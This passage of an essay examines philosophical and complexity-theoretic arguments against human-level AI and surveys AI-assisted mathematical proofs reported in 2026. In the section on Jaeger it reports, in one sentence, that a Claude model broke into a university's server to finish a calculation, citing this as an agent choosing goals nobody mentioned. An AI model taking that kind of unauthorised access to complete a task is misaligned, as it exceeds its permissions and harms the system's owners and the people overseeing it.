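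That month California also barred Waymo's cars from freeways, after several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Landgrebe and Smith would expect a machine to fail in unusual situations like these. The weakness they identified is real, but the cars still drive on city streets and, at least by the company's own figures, are safer than human drivers on average.

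The complexity of minds may be a reason to worry more about AI. Astral Codex Ten's reviewer suggests that the book's arguments show that aligning AI, meaning reliably giving it the aims its developers intend, is impossible, not that AI itself is impossible. If people can build complex systems but cannot model them, they cannot prove in advance that a system will behave safely. Landgrebe and Smith would reject the premise that people can build such systems, since they think a machine is always a logic system. But for anyone who accepts it, any argument that intelligence is unpredictable also applies to intelligent machines.

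### Dreyfus and the need for a body

An older objection is that intelligence comes from living in the world with a body. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that computers have no body, no childhood and no cultural practice, and so cannot acquire human-like intelligence. A person knows her way around a kitchen from years of cooking and watching other people, not from looking up rules about kitchens.

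Dreyfus was writing about programs that followed explicit rules about symbols. Fjelland reports that the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig replied that a better title for Dreyfus's book would have been *What First-Order Logical Rule-Based Systems Without Learning Can't Do*. Neural networks learn from examples, and they learn much that nobody can state as a rule. So Dreyfus was largely right about the programs of his day, but he explained their limits partly by their reliance on explicit rules, and that part of his explanation does not apply to neural networks. Fjelland disagrees and thinks chatbots have the weaknesses Dreyfus identified fifty years ago.

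Language models have no childhood, but they learn from an enormous amount of text written by people who had one. In Daily Philosophy's *The Myth of Thinking Machines*, an exchange between two writers, Andreas Matthias asks Microsoft's chatbot how his bedroom would feel if he painted it bright red, and how the color might affect his sleep. The chatbot sensibly answers that the room might feel cozy but stimulating, and suggests using red as an accent instead. Matthias concludes that human descriptions of bodily experience can give a model a working grasp of what bodies do.

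How much the lack of a body matters depends on the task. Many intellectual tasks, such as writing software or planning a campaign, consist largely of working with words and symbols, and second-hand knowledge of bodies may be enough for them. UCLA Health's *AI can describe human experiences but lacks experience in an actual 'body'* points out that a person passing the salt, by contrast, draws on a lifetime of knowing where her hand is and what a saltshaker feels like. People rarely write such things down, and many would be hard to put into words. A machine without this knowledge would be clumsy, but that would not stop it from designing a weapon or emptying a bank account.

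### Machines that do not make themselves

Some recent critics think being alive is what matters. The most detailed version of this argument is *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023), in which Johannes Jaeger of the University of Vienna lists three differences between organisms and algorithms.

Organisms make themselves. A cell builds its own proteins, maintains the conditions in which they fold into working shapes, and controls what passes through its membrane. The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called this autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self" and "making". Jaeger argues that it gives every organism, even a bacterium, its own goal of continuing to exist, whereas an algorithm's goals always come from somebody else.

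Organisms also do not separate software from hardware, whereas engineers design computers to keep the two apart. They live in what Jaeger calls a large world, where information is scarce and misleading and most problems are ill-defined. An algorithm operates in a small world of data that somebody has already put into a definite format.

Jaeger concludes that no algorithm can be a true agent, even inside a robot, and that superintelligence is a myth. His reasoning relies on a broad definition of general intelligence, which includes setting one's own goals. If only self-making things can set their own goals, a computer cannot have general intelligence under this definition. But the definition makes no difference to what a computer can get done, and Jaeger allows that algorithms may outdo people at specific tasks. Although he calls this mimicry, a plan produced that way can still be good.

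A machine can be dangerous even if its goals come from outside it. According to Daily Philosophy, the philosopher Alva Noë holds that computers have no concerns of their own. Matthias replies that soldiers in an invading army may have no intrinsic need to invade either. They follow orders, and he thinks obedient robots would be dangerous for the same reason. An agent given a goal can also choose intermediate goals that nobody mentioned, as the Claude model did when it broke into a university's server to finish a calculation.

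Jaeger's other differences are no more reassuring. The separation of software from hardware makes programs easy to copy. As for the small world, a language model receives everything as tokens, but a human brain receives everything as nerve impulses, and people still deal with ambiguous situations. The web pages that AI agents deal with contain broken forms, vague instructions and other problems that no developer listed in advance.

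*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) argues that self-making contributes to thinking in a way that a computer cannot match. One of its reasons is that computation exists only relative to an observer, a premise it shares with Lerchner. It also describes *Stentor coeruleus*, a single-celled organism without a nervous system that learns to ignore repeated taps. As the taps continue, it becomes less and less likely to contract, and the effect is reversible. This shows that learning does not require neurons, but not that it requires life, since a programmer can produce the same pattern with a number that falls at each tap and slowly recovers.

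Neurons must make proteins to survive, and a chess player must digest food, but it doesn't follow that either process is part of working out a move. To show that a machine without metabolism could not match human capability, these critics would have to name a task and explain which step of it depends on metabolism. Muñoz, Bernacer, Noë and Thompson conclude that AI will never acquire human-level intelligence. The reason given in Daily Philosophy is that language models have no body, but that applies only to language models as they are now, not to everything people might build.

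Noë, in *Rage against the machine*, goes further and writes that computers "don't actually do anything", not even compute. But he accepts that people can use them to invent and solve problems, and that the new AI is reshaping industry and warfare. In his terms, when a pilotless drone is used in an attack, the attacker is its maker or user, not the drone. That may be the right way to assign blame, but the people below are in the same danger either way.

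### Giving machines bodies

If a body is what computers lack, engineers can try to provide one, and in late 2026 they were making progress. Google DeepMind announced in November that a humanoid robot running its Gemini Robotics 2.5 models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 per cent success. That month, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis reported how well general-purpose language models controlled a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts.

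The language-model result is the more surprising of the two, because it suggests that some of what such models have learned carries over to controlling a body. But the best of them still failed in 39 attempts out of 100, and that was in a simulation, which includes difficulties such as slippery surfaces only if a programmer adds them. The Mercedes-Benz trial was a proof of concept in a factory, which is far more orderly than a family kitchen. A success rate of 96 per cent also means 40 failures in a shift of 1,000 parts. People remain much better than robots at handling unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar places. Dreyfus's objection has therefore become a question about how fast robotics will improve.

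These robots do not overcome Jaeger's objection, since none of them grows or makes its own parts. Even people who tie the mind closely to life disagree about how much that matters. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) distinguishes strict theories, which require a metabolism, from "soft" ones, which would allow for a machine that maintained and regulated itself in some other way. A robot that monitored its battery, avoided damage and replaced worn parts might satisfy a soft theory. *Cognition spaces* (2026) judges that engineers are far from matching organisms, whose many nested parts are constantly replaced while the whole remains the same individual. It adds that unexpected complexity tends to emerge wherever evolution or learning can operate, including in artificial settings.

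If the strict theories are right, engineers could still work with living material. Simon mentions neural organoids, small clusters of living nerve cells that people can grow and program, as systems that have the features of complexity even if nothing digital does. Jaeger himself predicts that AGI, if anybody ever creates it, will come from a biological laboratory.

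## Is human-level intelligence too hard to learn from data?

The reply to Landgrebe and Smith was that developers who cannot write down a model of the mind can still try to train a program on examples of what people say and do. This assumes that training can find a suitable program in a reasonable time. If training would take billions of years, it would make little practical difference that such a program exists.

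In 2024, Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands, and five co-authors published what they describe as a formal proof that creating human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable" (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*). They grant that human thought is a form of computation, so they do not dispute the possibility claim. But they conclude that any AI system people build in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy". If the proof works, it is a very strong objection to the reachability claim, because it covers every possible learning method, including those not yet invented.

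### Problems that take too long

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. Sorting a list of names is tractable. A method that tries every combination of $n$ yes-or-no choices needs $2^n$ steps. For $n = 100$, $n^2$ is 10,000, but $2^{100}$ is about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$. A computer that tried a billion combinations a second would need about 40 trillion years. A computer a thousand times as fast could handle only ten more choices in the same time.

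NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. The standard example is satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of deciding whether one can make each letter in a list of conditions, such as "A or not B" and "B or C", true or false so that every condition holds. Checking a proposed answer is quick, but finding one may mean trying a great many. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, so they take a proof that a problem is NP-hard as a strong reason to think it intractable.

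### The AI-by-Learning problem

To use these ideas, van Rooij and her colleagues had to turn "build a human-like AI" into a mathematical problem, which they call AI-by-Learning. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw as many samples as she likes from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$. Each sample pairs a situation $s$ with something a person might do in it, and both are strings of 0s and 1s. She has to find an algorithm $A$ for which

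$$\Pr\left[A(s) \in B_s\right] - \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} \ge \epsilon(n)$$

- $n$ is the number of bits it takes to describe a situation. The probability $\Pr$ is for a situation $s$ drawn at random from $\mathcal{D}_n$, the distribution for situations of that size.
- $A(s)$ is what the algorithm does in situation $s$.
- $B$ is the set of all possible behaviours, and $B_s$ contains those that a human might show in situation $s$. The fraction $|B_s|/|B|$ is therefore the success rate of somebody who picks behaviours at random.
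- $\epsilon(n)$ is the margin by which the algorithm has to beat that rate.
- $L_A$ is the program that describes $A$, in a programming language $\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{A}}$ that the engineer has chosen. Its length must be at most $K$, which represents the memory she has available.
- $\delta(n)$ is the probability with which her method must find such a program, since she may be unlucky with her samples.

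Both $\epsilon(n)$ and $\delta(n)$ can be small as long as they are "non-negligible", meaning at least $1/n^d$ for some fixed $d$ once $n$ is large. Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours, 10 of which are human in any given situation, so a behaviour picked at random is human 1 per cent of the time. With $n = 100$ and $\epsilon(n) = 1/n^2$, an algorithm passes if its behaviour is human at least 1.01 per cent of the time. If $\delta(n) = 1/n$, Dr Ingenia's method has to find such an algorithm in only 1 out of 100 attempts.

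The standard Dr Ingenia must meet is deliberately low. She also has error-free data, can use any method she likes, and is guaranteed that a suitable algorithm exists. Van Rooij and her colleagues reason that if her problem is intractable even under these conditions, the problem real developers face must be at least as hard.

### Telling a perfect rule from noise

The proof starts from a problem that has nothing to do with people. In Perfect-vs-Chance, a solver can sample pairs $(x, y)$, where $x$ is a string of $n$ bits and $y$ is a single bit. The solver also gets a number $k$ and a promise that one of two things is true:

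1. Some efficient program $M$ of size at most $k$ always gets $y$ right, so $\Pr[M(x) = y] = 1$.
2. No program of size at most $k$ does noticeably better than a coin toss, so for all of them $\Pr[M(x) = y] \le \frac{1}{2} + 1/2^{\,n^{1-\delta}}$.

Here $\delta$ is a constant between 0 and 1, unrelated to $\delta(n)$ above. If $\delta$ is one half and $n$ is 10,000, the last term is $1/2^{100}$, far too small to detect. The solver has to determine which of the two is true.

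Perfection and guesswork are so far apart that this sounds easy. But the solver does not have the program, and failing to find one does not show that there isn't one. The theorist Shuichi Hirahara proved that the problem is NP-hard (Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*). Van Rooij and her colleagues then argue by contradiction. Suppose somebody had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. She could use it on Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

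1. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance, call each $x$ a "situation" and each $y$ a "behaviour", and set $K = k$. There are two possible behaviours and one is right, so chance is one half.
2. Run the learning method on some samples to get an algorithm.
3. Test the algorithm on fresh samples and count its correct answers.
4. Repeat this many times and keep the best algorithm.
5. Answer "perfect" if the best algorithm clearly beats a coin toss, and "chance" if it does not.

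If a perfect program exists, the learning method must sometimes find a program that beats chance. Even if only one run in a hundred succeeds, the probability that a thousand runs all fail is about 1 in 23,000. If no program of that size beats chance, the method cannot produce one that does. The procedure would therefore almost always give the right answer, and since every step is fast, it would be a fast solution to an NP-hard problem. Assuming no such solution exists, there is no fast method for AI-by-Learning either. Van Rooij and her colleagues call this the Ingenia theorem.

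### Any behaviour, or human behaviour?

The problem is in the first step of the procedure, because calling $x$ a situation and $y$ a behaviour does not make them human situations and behaviours. Dr Ingenia needed a method that works on what people do, but the proof needs one that works on whatever Perfect-vs-Chance supplies. Michael Guerzhoy, of the University of Toronto, identified this gap soon after the paper came out, in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024).

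He points out that $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of human behaviour in the description of Dr Ingenia's task, but in the proof it is any distribution that a computer can sample in polynomial time. On the first reading the proof fails, because a method might learn human behaviour well and be useless on other distributions. On the second reading the proof works, but it shows only that no fast method can learn every rule that is easy to follow, which computer scientists have known, at least in outline, since the 1980s.

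Guerzhoy also shows that the argument would rule out learning that is known to be possible. The proof uses no facts about people, so it still works if "human behaviour" is replaced with "the labels of the photographs in ImageNet", a large collection on which researchers test image recognition. It would follow that learning to label those photographs is intractable, yet a neural network learned to do it in 2012. The same proof would even make it intractable to learn to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128, on a scale from 0 to 255.

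The closest van Rooij comes to an answer is a remark that Guerzhoy mentions. She considers it significant that the proof covers only distributions a computer can sample in polynomial time, so they are not completely arbitrary. That restriction excludes some distributions but still allows many that look nothing like human behaviour. For example, people might reply to every question with gibberish, or each reply might be the output of a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly recover the input from the output.

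Two years later, van Rooij and Guest (2026) repeated the result in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* without addressing Guerzhoy's objection. They warned psychologists not to replace human participants with AI systems, and wrote that the sun would die out before anyone created AGI through machine learning. They had slightly softened their wording since the preprint, changing the claim that AI systems "cannot possibly" approximate human cognition reliably to "cannot realistically". In Radboud University's less careful press release, *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, van Rooij says that AI systems can never be trained enough to reach human-level cognition, and will not even get close.

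The preprint also accepts that AI systems may mimic people on "well-circumscribed tasks", though not across all domains. This is a problem for its argument because the theorem sets such a low bar. In the example with 1,000 behaviours, a program that did something human in a tenth of situations and picked at random in the rest would score 10.9 per cent, and it needed only 1.01 per cent. Success at a few common tasks would therefore be enough. Van Rooij and Guest could answer that the theorem is about what happens as situations grow more complex, so success with situations of today's size proves nothing about more complex ones. That is correct, but they would then need evidence that performance falls to chance as complexity increases. The theorem provides such evidence only if human behaviour is as hard to learn as the worst distributions it covers.

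### How structure makes learning possible

How well a learner can predict new cases from examples depends on the kind of rule behind them. There are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ strings of 10 bits. A yes-or-no rule assigns an answer to each string, so there are $2^{1024}$ possible rules, a number with 309 digits. Suppose somebody picks one of these rules at random and reveals its answers for 100 strings. The other 924 answers could still be anything, so $2^{924}$ rules fit the examples. Exactly half of those rules assign yes to any given new string, so no learner can do better than a coin toss.

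Now suppose the rule is "yes if more than half the bits are 1", and the learner considers only rules of the form "yes if at least $t$ of the bits are 1". There are twelve such rules, from $t = 0$ (always yes) to $t = 11$ (always no). Once the learner has seen a string with five 1s labelled "no" and a string with six 1s labelled "yes", only $t = 6$ fits. Twenty random strings will include both kinds about 99 times in 100. Guerzhoy's brightness test is a similar rule, with pixels in place of bits.

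Random rules are hard to learn because the examples contain too little information. The Ingenia theorem concerns a different difficulty, since a short program explains all the data in the first case of Perfect-vs-Chance. If that program is 100 bits long, about 130 examples would rule out almost every candidate that does no better than guessing. But there are $2^{100}$ candidates, and trying them one by one would take the 40 trillion years mentioned earlier. Structure helps here too, because a learner that knows what sort of program to expect doesn't have to try them all.

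A learner's inductive bias is the set of preferences among rules that it brings to the data. A bias helps only if it suits the problem. The learner with twelve candidates would do badly if the correct rule were "yes if the third bit is 1", which is simpler but not on its list. Convolutional neural networks, the type that succeeded on ImageNet, look for the same small patterns in every part of a picture. That suits photographs, because a cat looks much the same in the left corner as in the right.

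Human behaviour has plenty of structure that an inductive bias can exploit. For example, chess players make legal moves, and speakers mostly follow the grammar of their language. According to a report in Neerlandistiek (2024) of a talk by van Rooij, her result is that learning is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". A good inductive bias amounts to an additional assumption that happens to be true.

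Children are some evidence that suitable biases exist. A child learns the language and manners of wherever she grows up from a few years of examples. She starts with a brain that evolution has suited to the task, and nobody knows how to give a machine the same start. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce that brain, but it did so without trying every possible one.

### Hard in the worst case

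NP-hardness describes the worst cases of a problem. SAT is NP-hard, but a fast method always works when every condition mentions at most two letters, as in "A or not B". So a particular list of conditions isn't necessarily hard just because SAT is. Guerzhoy objects to the theorem on the same grounds: it shows that every fast learning method fails on some distribution, but nobody has shown that human behaviour is such a distribution.

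We also can't assume that typical cases are as hard as the worst ones. No one has ruled out "Heuristica", an imaginary world in which problems in NP are hard in the worst case but easy on average, and Hirahara lists doing so as a major open problem. Typical difficulty is linked to learning. *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland*, by Hirahara and Nanashima, proves, roughly, that NP is hard on average exactly when estimating how short a program could account for some data is hard on average. But an average over many learning problems would not settle how hard it is to learn from people, which is only one of those problems.

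In the hard cases that Hirahara's proof constructs, the answers follow a linear rule, such as "yes if an odd number of the bits in positions 2, 5 and 9 are 1". Gaussian elimination, a standard method for solving simultaneous equations, finds such a rule quickly. As Hirahara notes, the NP-hard part is deciding whether the rule fits into a short program. Writing out a linear rule takes only about one bit for each position in the input, so a learner that could use programs slightly longer than a single input would get these cases right, and the reduction would no longer work on them. The weights of a large language model take up far more memory than any text it can take as input, so its developers don't face such a tight limit on program length.

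If certain codes are secure, as cryptographers assume, then there are rules that no fast learner can learn, however large its programs are. That would be a better starting point for a proof that human-level intelligence is too hard to learn, but someone would still have to show that human behaviour involves such rules.

### What a repaired proof would need

Anyone repairing the proof first has to define human-like behaviour precisely enough to prove theorems about it. They then have to show that learning this behaviour in particular, not just some distribution, is as hard as a problem known to be intractable.

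One argument that human-level intelligence is too hard to learn is that people can follow more or less any algorithm with pen and paper, including algorithms that scramble their input. Guerzhoy sees several difficulties with this argument. If the training data include the intermediate steps that people write down, learning may become much easier. If the data include computer code for the same algorithm, the learner might only have to run it. And failing to predict some kinds of behaviour would not show that a machine falls short of human intelligence. For example, when somebody enciphers a message with a one-time pad, a secret random key as long as the message, neither a machine nor another person can predict the result without the key.

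Inductive bias is a deeper obstacle to proving that human-level intelligence is too hard to learn. A problem can be NP-hard only if it has infinitely many cases, whereas human behaviour is one particular thing to be learned. For any one computable rule, some learner does well, if only because it has the right answer built in, and complexity theory cannot rule out that learner. A proof would have to show that people could never find a good enough bias in the time they have, which depends on facts about brains, engineers and the world that are hard to put into a theorem.

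None of this shows that learning will succeed. Guerzhoy says he has not proved the opposite of the theorem, and he allows that people may never discover the needed biases. He also agrees with van Rooij and her colleagues that nobody has proved AGI to be inevitable. Van Rooij and her colleagues have good reason to object to companies that talk as though it were, since a run of improvements does not guarantee another.

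Even if the proof were repaired, it might not rule out a dangerous machine, because Dr Ingenia's task is to reproduce what people do. Van Rooij and her colleagues write "human-like or human-level" as if the two went together, but a chess program can win with moves that no grandmaster would consider. Developers can also train a system on results, such as whether it won the game or whether its code passed the tests, without training it to imitate people. A program that broke into a bank's computers by a route no human would have tried would be dangerous even though it wasn't human-like.

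## Can machines produce ideas that were not in their data?

A system that learns from whether its code passed the tests might find methods that no person has used. But many critics believe a machine can only rearrange what people have put into it. If they are right, machines could work faster and know more than people, but they could never produce the new science and strategies that, in the argument about risk, let them overpower humanity.

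### Lovelace's objection

Ada Lovelace raised this objection in 1843, in her published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished building. She wrote that the machine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

Turing answered Lovelace in 1950. He thought that she had described the one machine she knew about, which gave her no reason to expect more of it, and that other machines might not share its limits. To the stronger claim that a machine can never do anything really new, he replied that nobody can be certain a person's original work did not grow out of what they were taught. He also rejected the claim that machines cannot surprise anyone, because they often surprised him. He thought people who make this claim assume that knowing a set of facts means knowing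 everything that follows from them. Euclid's axioms, for example, fit on a page, but mathematicians were still discovering new consequences two thousand years later.

Turing also proposed building a machine that learns, and expected its teacher to have little idea of what was going on inside it. Large language models are machines of this kind. A trained model can write a passable sonnet, though nobody knows how to order a computer, in Lovelace's sense, to write one. Today's critics therefore argue that a model is limited by its data instead of its instructions. They say a model that has learned which words tend to follow which can repeat or blend what people have written, but cannot add to it.

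### Deutsch's universal explainers

David Deutsch has developed this view furthest. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he argues that science grows by creating explanations, and that a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that it stops working if its details are changed. The Greeks explained winter by the goddess Persephone's yearly return to the underworld, but a different god with a different motive would have explained it just as well. The modern explanation is that the Earth's axis is tilted, and nobody can replace the tilt with something else and still explain why Australia has summer in December.

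Deutsch, following the philosopher Karl Popper, argues that people reach such explanations by guessing and then looking for faults in their guesses, not by extracting them from data. In the essay that calls AGI possible, he says he had seen thousands of times, without exception, that the year began with "19". Yet he was not surprised when it began with "20", and he expected the next "19" to be 17,000 years away. He could expect something that nobody had ever observed because he had an explanation of how calendars work.

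David Deutsch calls people "universal explainers" because he thinks they can explain anything that has an explanation. He argues that a suitable program could do the same, so AGI is possible. But nobody understands how people create explanations, and Deutsch thinks that nobody can write the program until a philosophical breakthrough supplies that understanding, and that more chips and more text would not help.

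One of his followers, who had regarded AI as humanity's greatest threat for about ten years, gave up that belief on these grounds. The follower argues that Darwin did not derive evolution from measurements of beaks, and Einstein did not calculate relativity from examples. On this view, language models remix their training text, so larger ones will automate more narrow tasks and leave invention to people. The follower also argues that a machine that could invent would be a person, so it would deserve cooperation instead of confinement, and it should surpass people morally as well as intellectually. The claim about moral superiority depends on great intelligence bringing good aims, which contradicts the orthogonality thesis.

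The calendar example shows that good prediction can require more than extending a pattern. It doesn't show that a trained network can only extend patterns, because a network that has learned how calendars work can handle the year 2000. Deutsch's own account of how knowledge grows also suggests that machines have a better chance of producing new ideas than he allows. He says biological evolution creates knowledge, although not explanations, and it does so without any understanding. Mutations vary the genes, and selection removes the failures. A program that proposes thousands of ideas and discards those that fail a test works in a similar way. To deny that such a program can create knowledge, Deutsch has to say that training on existing text restricts what it can propose.

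If this is right, present systems should do well where known methods are enough and fail on problems that need a new idea, however large the systems become. Mathematics is a good place to test this prediction, because the proof of an open problem cannot have been in the training data and a computer can check whether the proof is correct. But if a system solves such a problem, anyone can rescue the prediction by saying that the problem didn't need a new idea. The fairest tests are therefore problems where somebody said beforehand what a solution would take.

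### The counterexamples of May and July

In May 2026 an OpenAI model refuted a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) calls this the first historically significant proof from an AI model, although people improved on it substantially within weeks.

The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939, fell in July. It concerns maps that use polynomial formulas to send each point to another point, such as

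$$(x, y) \mapsto (x,\; y + x^2)$$

A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks space near each point. If the determinant is not zero at a point, the map sends any two different points close enough to that point to different places. In this example the determinant is 1 everywhere, and subtracting $x^2$ from the second coordinate undoes the map. Keller conjectured that polynomial formulas can undo any polynomial map whose determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere.

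Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample that an AI model had found. It is a map whose determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends three different points to the same place, so it has no inverse. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that the mathematician Akhil Mathew had suggested the problem to Alpöge. By the next morning somebody had checked the result in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. People posed and chose the problem, and the machine found the map. Mathew complained that such results provide the "how" without the "why".

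Neither result refutes the view that machines only recombine. The model that solved Erdős's problem used ideas from algebraic number theory, a distant field. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (August 2026) argues that an expert in that field who looked for a counterexample would probably have found one, but that no such expert had a reason to look. It says that AI's results up to then were either counterexamples or new applications of known techniques, and that none had required an extensive new theory. But it counts spotting an unexpected connection as a form of creativity, and predicts that AI will develop the other forms sooner rather than later.

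### Gowers on why examples suit machines

Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, had been revising his opinion of the models upwards all year. In May he reported in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (2026) that the model had produced PhD-level research in about an hour with no serious mathematical help from him. Three months later he asked in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026) why the models' most famous results were nearly all examples or counterexamples. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* dates the second post to 12 August, before all the autumn proofs.

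Gowers rejects the obvious explanation, that models are good at proving statements of the form "there is an object with this property", because many ordinary theorems can take that form too. Ivan Vinogradov proved that there is a number N such that every odd number above N is the sum of three primes, but nobody thinks of him as having searched for N. Mathematicians also search for objects when they prove general theorems, such as an intermediate statement that is both true and useful.

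Gowers looks instead at how the models search. They can draw on a great deal of mathematics and make many more failed attempts than a person can. That suits some ways of finding an example, such as trying the standard ones in turn, or picking one at random and showing that it probably works. Other ways depend on judgement, as when a mathematician guesses, works out why the guess failed and guesses again, which is a waste of time unless the guesses are getting better. Gowers calls the sense of whether one is making progress a "nose", and his impression was that the models did not quite have it yet. Their responses repeatedly described reducing his problem to a narrower one, which stopped sounding promising after it had happened five times without obvious progress.

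Being able to recognize promising moves makes a much deeper search possible. Suppose that each step offers ten plausible moves. A machine that can try a billion sequences can explore every possibility up to nine steps deep. At thirty steps there are $10^{30}$ sequences, far too many for any computer. But somebody who could always tell which two of the ten moves were promising would have only $2^{30}$ sequences to consider, or about a billion.

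Gowers gave two reasons why larger models might not automatically develop a nose for promising directions. Published proofs leave out the dead ends, so the training data contain few examples of good and bad directions. And a machine that can try almost everything has little need to learn what to leave out. He still expected machines to overcome this problem, probably quite soon. A proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, which concerns how many points one can choose in a certain kind of grid with no three in a line, would convince him. That solution far surpassed the earlier bounds by a method unlike anything he had thought of trying, and other mathematicians quickly began to find further uses for it.

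### Unique Games

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts containing 372 groups of results. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, and that the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. A single agent responding to a single prompt produced nearly all the results. In the prompt, which *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) quotes, OpenAI told the model that even if a problem was open, "the intention is that you should resolve it and present a full solution". Nobody knew how to carry out this order, so the model did what Lovelace had said the Analytical Engine could not do.

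One of the results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. A unique game is a puzzle in which each variable must be given a colour. Each condition links two variables and, for any colour of one, allows exactly one colour of the other. If every condition can be met, a solution is easy to find. One picks a colour for one variable, lets the conditions determine the colours of its neighbours and then of theirs, and tries another colour if this leads to a contradiction. Khot conjectured that the problem becomes very hard once a few conditions have to fail, so that with enough colours it is NP-hard even to tell puzzles in which 99 per cent of the conditions can hold from puzzles in which at most 1 per cent can. The proof implies that, for a large class of optimisation problems, even slightly beating a standard method of approximation is NP-hard.

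The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for many years. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) includes the messages she sent Aaronson, her husband, on the night of the release. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". In this field, a code is a way of writing out an answer with so much redundancy that a few spot checks will probably expose a wrong one. The new code was neither the "long code" nor the "short code" that experts already had. Moshkovitz called it a crazy recursive construction and "alien craziness". She also found the paper impossible to read without help from AI, partly because it used earlier work without explaining why that work applied.

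Her remark counts against the view that machines only recombine known techniques, since she knew the techniques in this area and did not recognise the code. But it was a first impression, and Aaronson wrote at the time that apparently no human had yet understood more than a few of the proofs. Mathematicians may still trace the construction back to familiar parts. If that made it mere recombination, much of human mathematics would be recombination too, as Turing suspected.

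Khot posed the conjecture, and other people built up the theory that the proof draws on. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), three computer scientists rushed to publish their own milestone result when rumours of OpenAI's proof reached them in September. It is harder to establish how little help the model had, because OpenAI did not release the prompts for the individual problems. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that people should treat claims about single prompts as unverified until others can repeat them (his remark appears in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). Lean has checked that the proof is correct, so this doubt concerns only how the model reached it.

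If OpenAI's figures are right, they are also evidence that the model did not simply try things until it got lucky, because three hours of a chatbot's computing allows little blind search. But the release seems to contain no results for most of the 4,000 problems, so the model looks brilliant partly because we see only its successes.

### Riemann

The Riemann hypothesis comes closest to a test described in advance. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line. This implies that the prime numbers are spread out about as evenly as they could be. In a March 2026 interview quoted in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, said mathematicians were pretty sure that a proof would take a new type of mathematics or a new connection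 between unconnected areas.

Machines made progress on the Riemann hypothesis in stages. In August Anthropic's Claude proved that at least 67.2 per cent of the zeros lie on the line, up from 41.6 per cent, after trying 650 ideas that did not work. James Maynard of Oxford told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea", which Claude's result seemed to provide, but he saw no pathway from such approaches to the hypothesis itself (Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*). In October OpenAI's model proved that a strip beside the line contains no zeros. Until then, the region that mathematicians had cleared of zeros grew thinner the further up they went. thezvi reports that this proof was one of the few results that took more than one prompt.

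On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day.

A person contributed much more to this proof than to the one for Unique Games. Alpöge started from a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, which proved a counterpart of the hypothesis in an easier area of mathematics. It used a technique from calculus that fails for whole numbers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge found a substitute, a chain of transformations, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. The transformations were theta lifts, an established tool in number theory, and Claude suggested making the length the square root of a quantity X in the argument (IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026)).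 Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and that he was not yet an expert in the parts it had worked out.

The guiding strategy was therefore Alpöge's, and it looks more like what Tao calls a new connection than a new type of mathematics. That fits Gowers's analysis quite well, since a person supplied the instinct for which approach to try. It does not fit the idea that a language model can only remix its training text, because Claude completed steps that nobody had taken before and that one of the best young mathematicians in the world could not yet fully follow. Understanding AI said in November that it was too early to tell whether the proof contained ideas that would be useful elsewhere.

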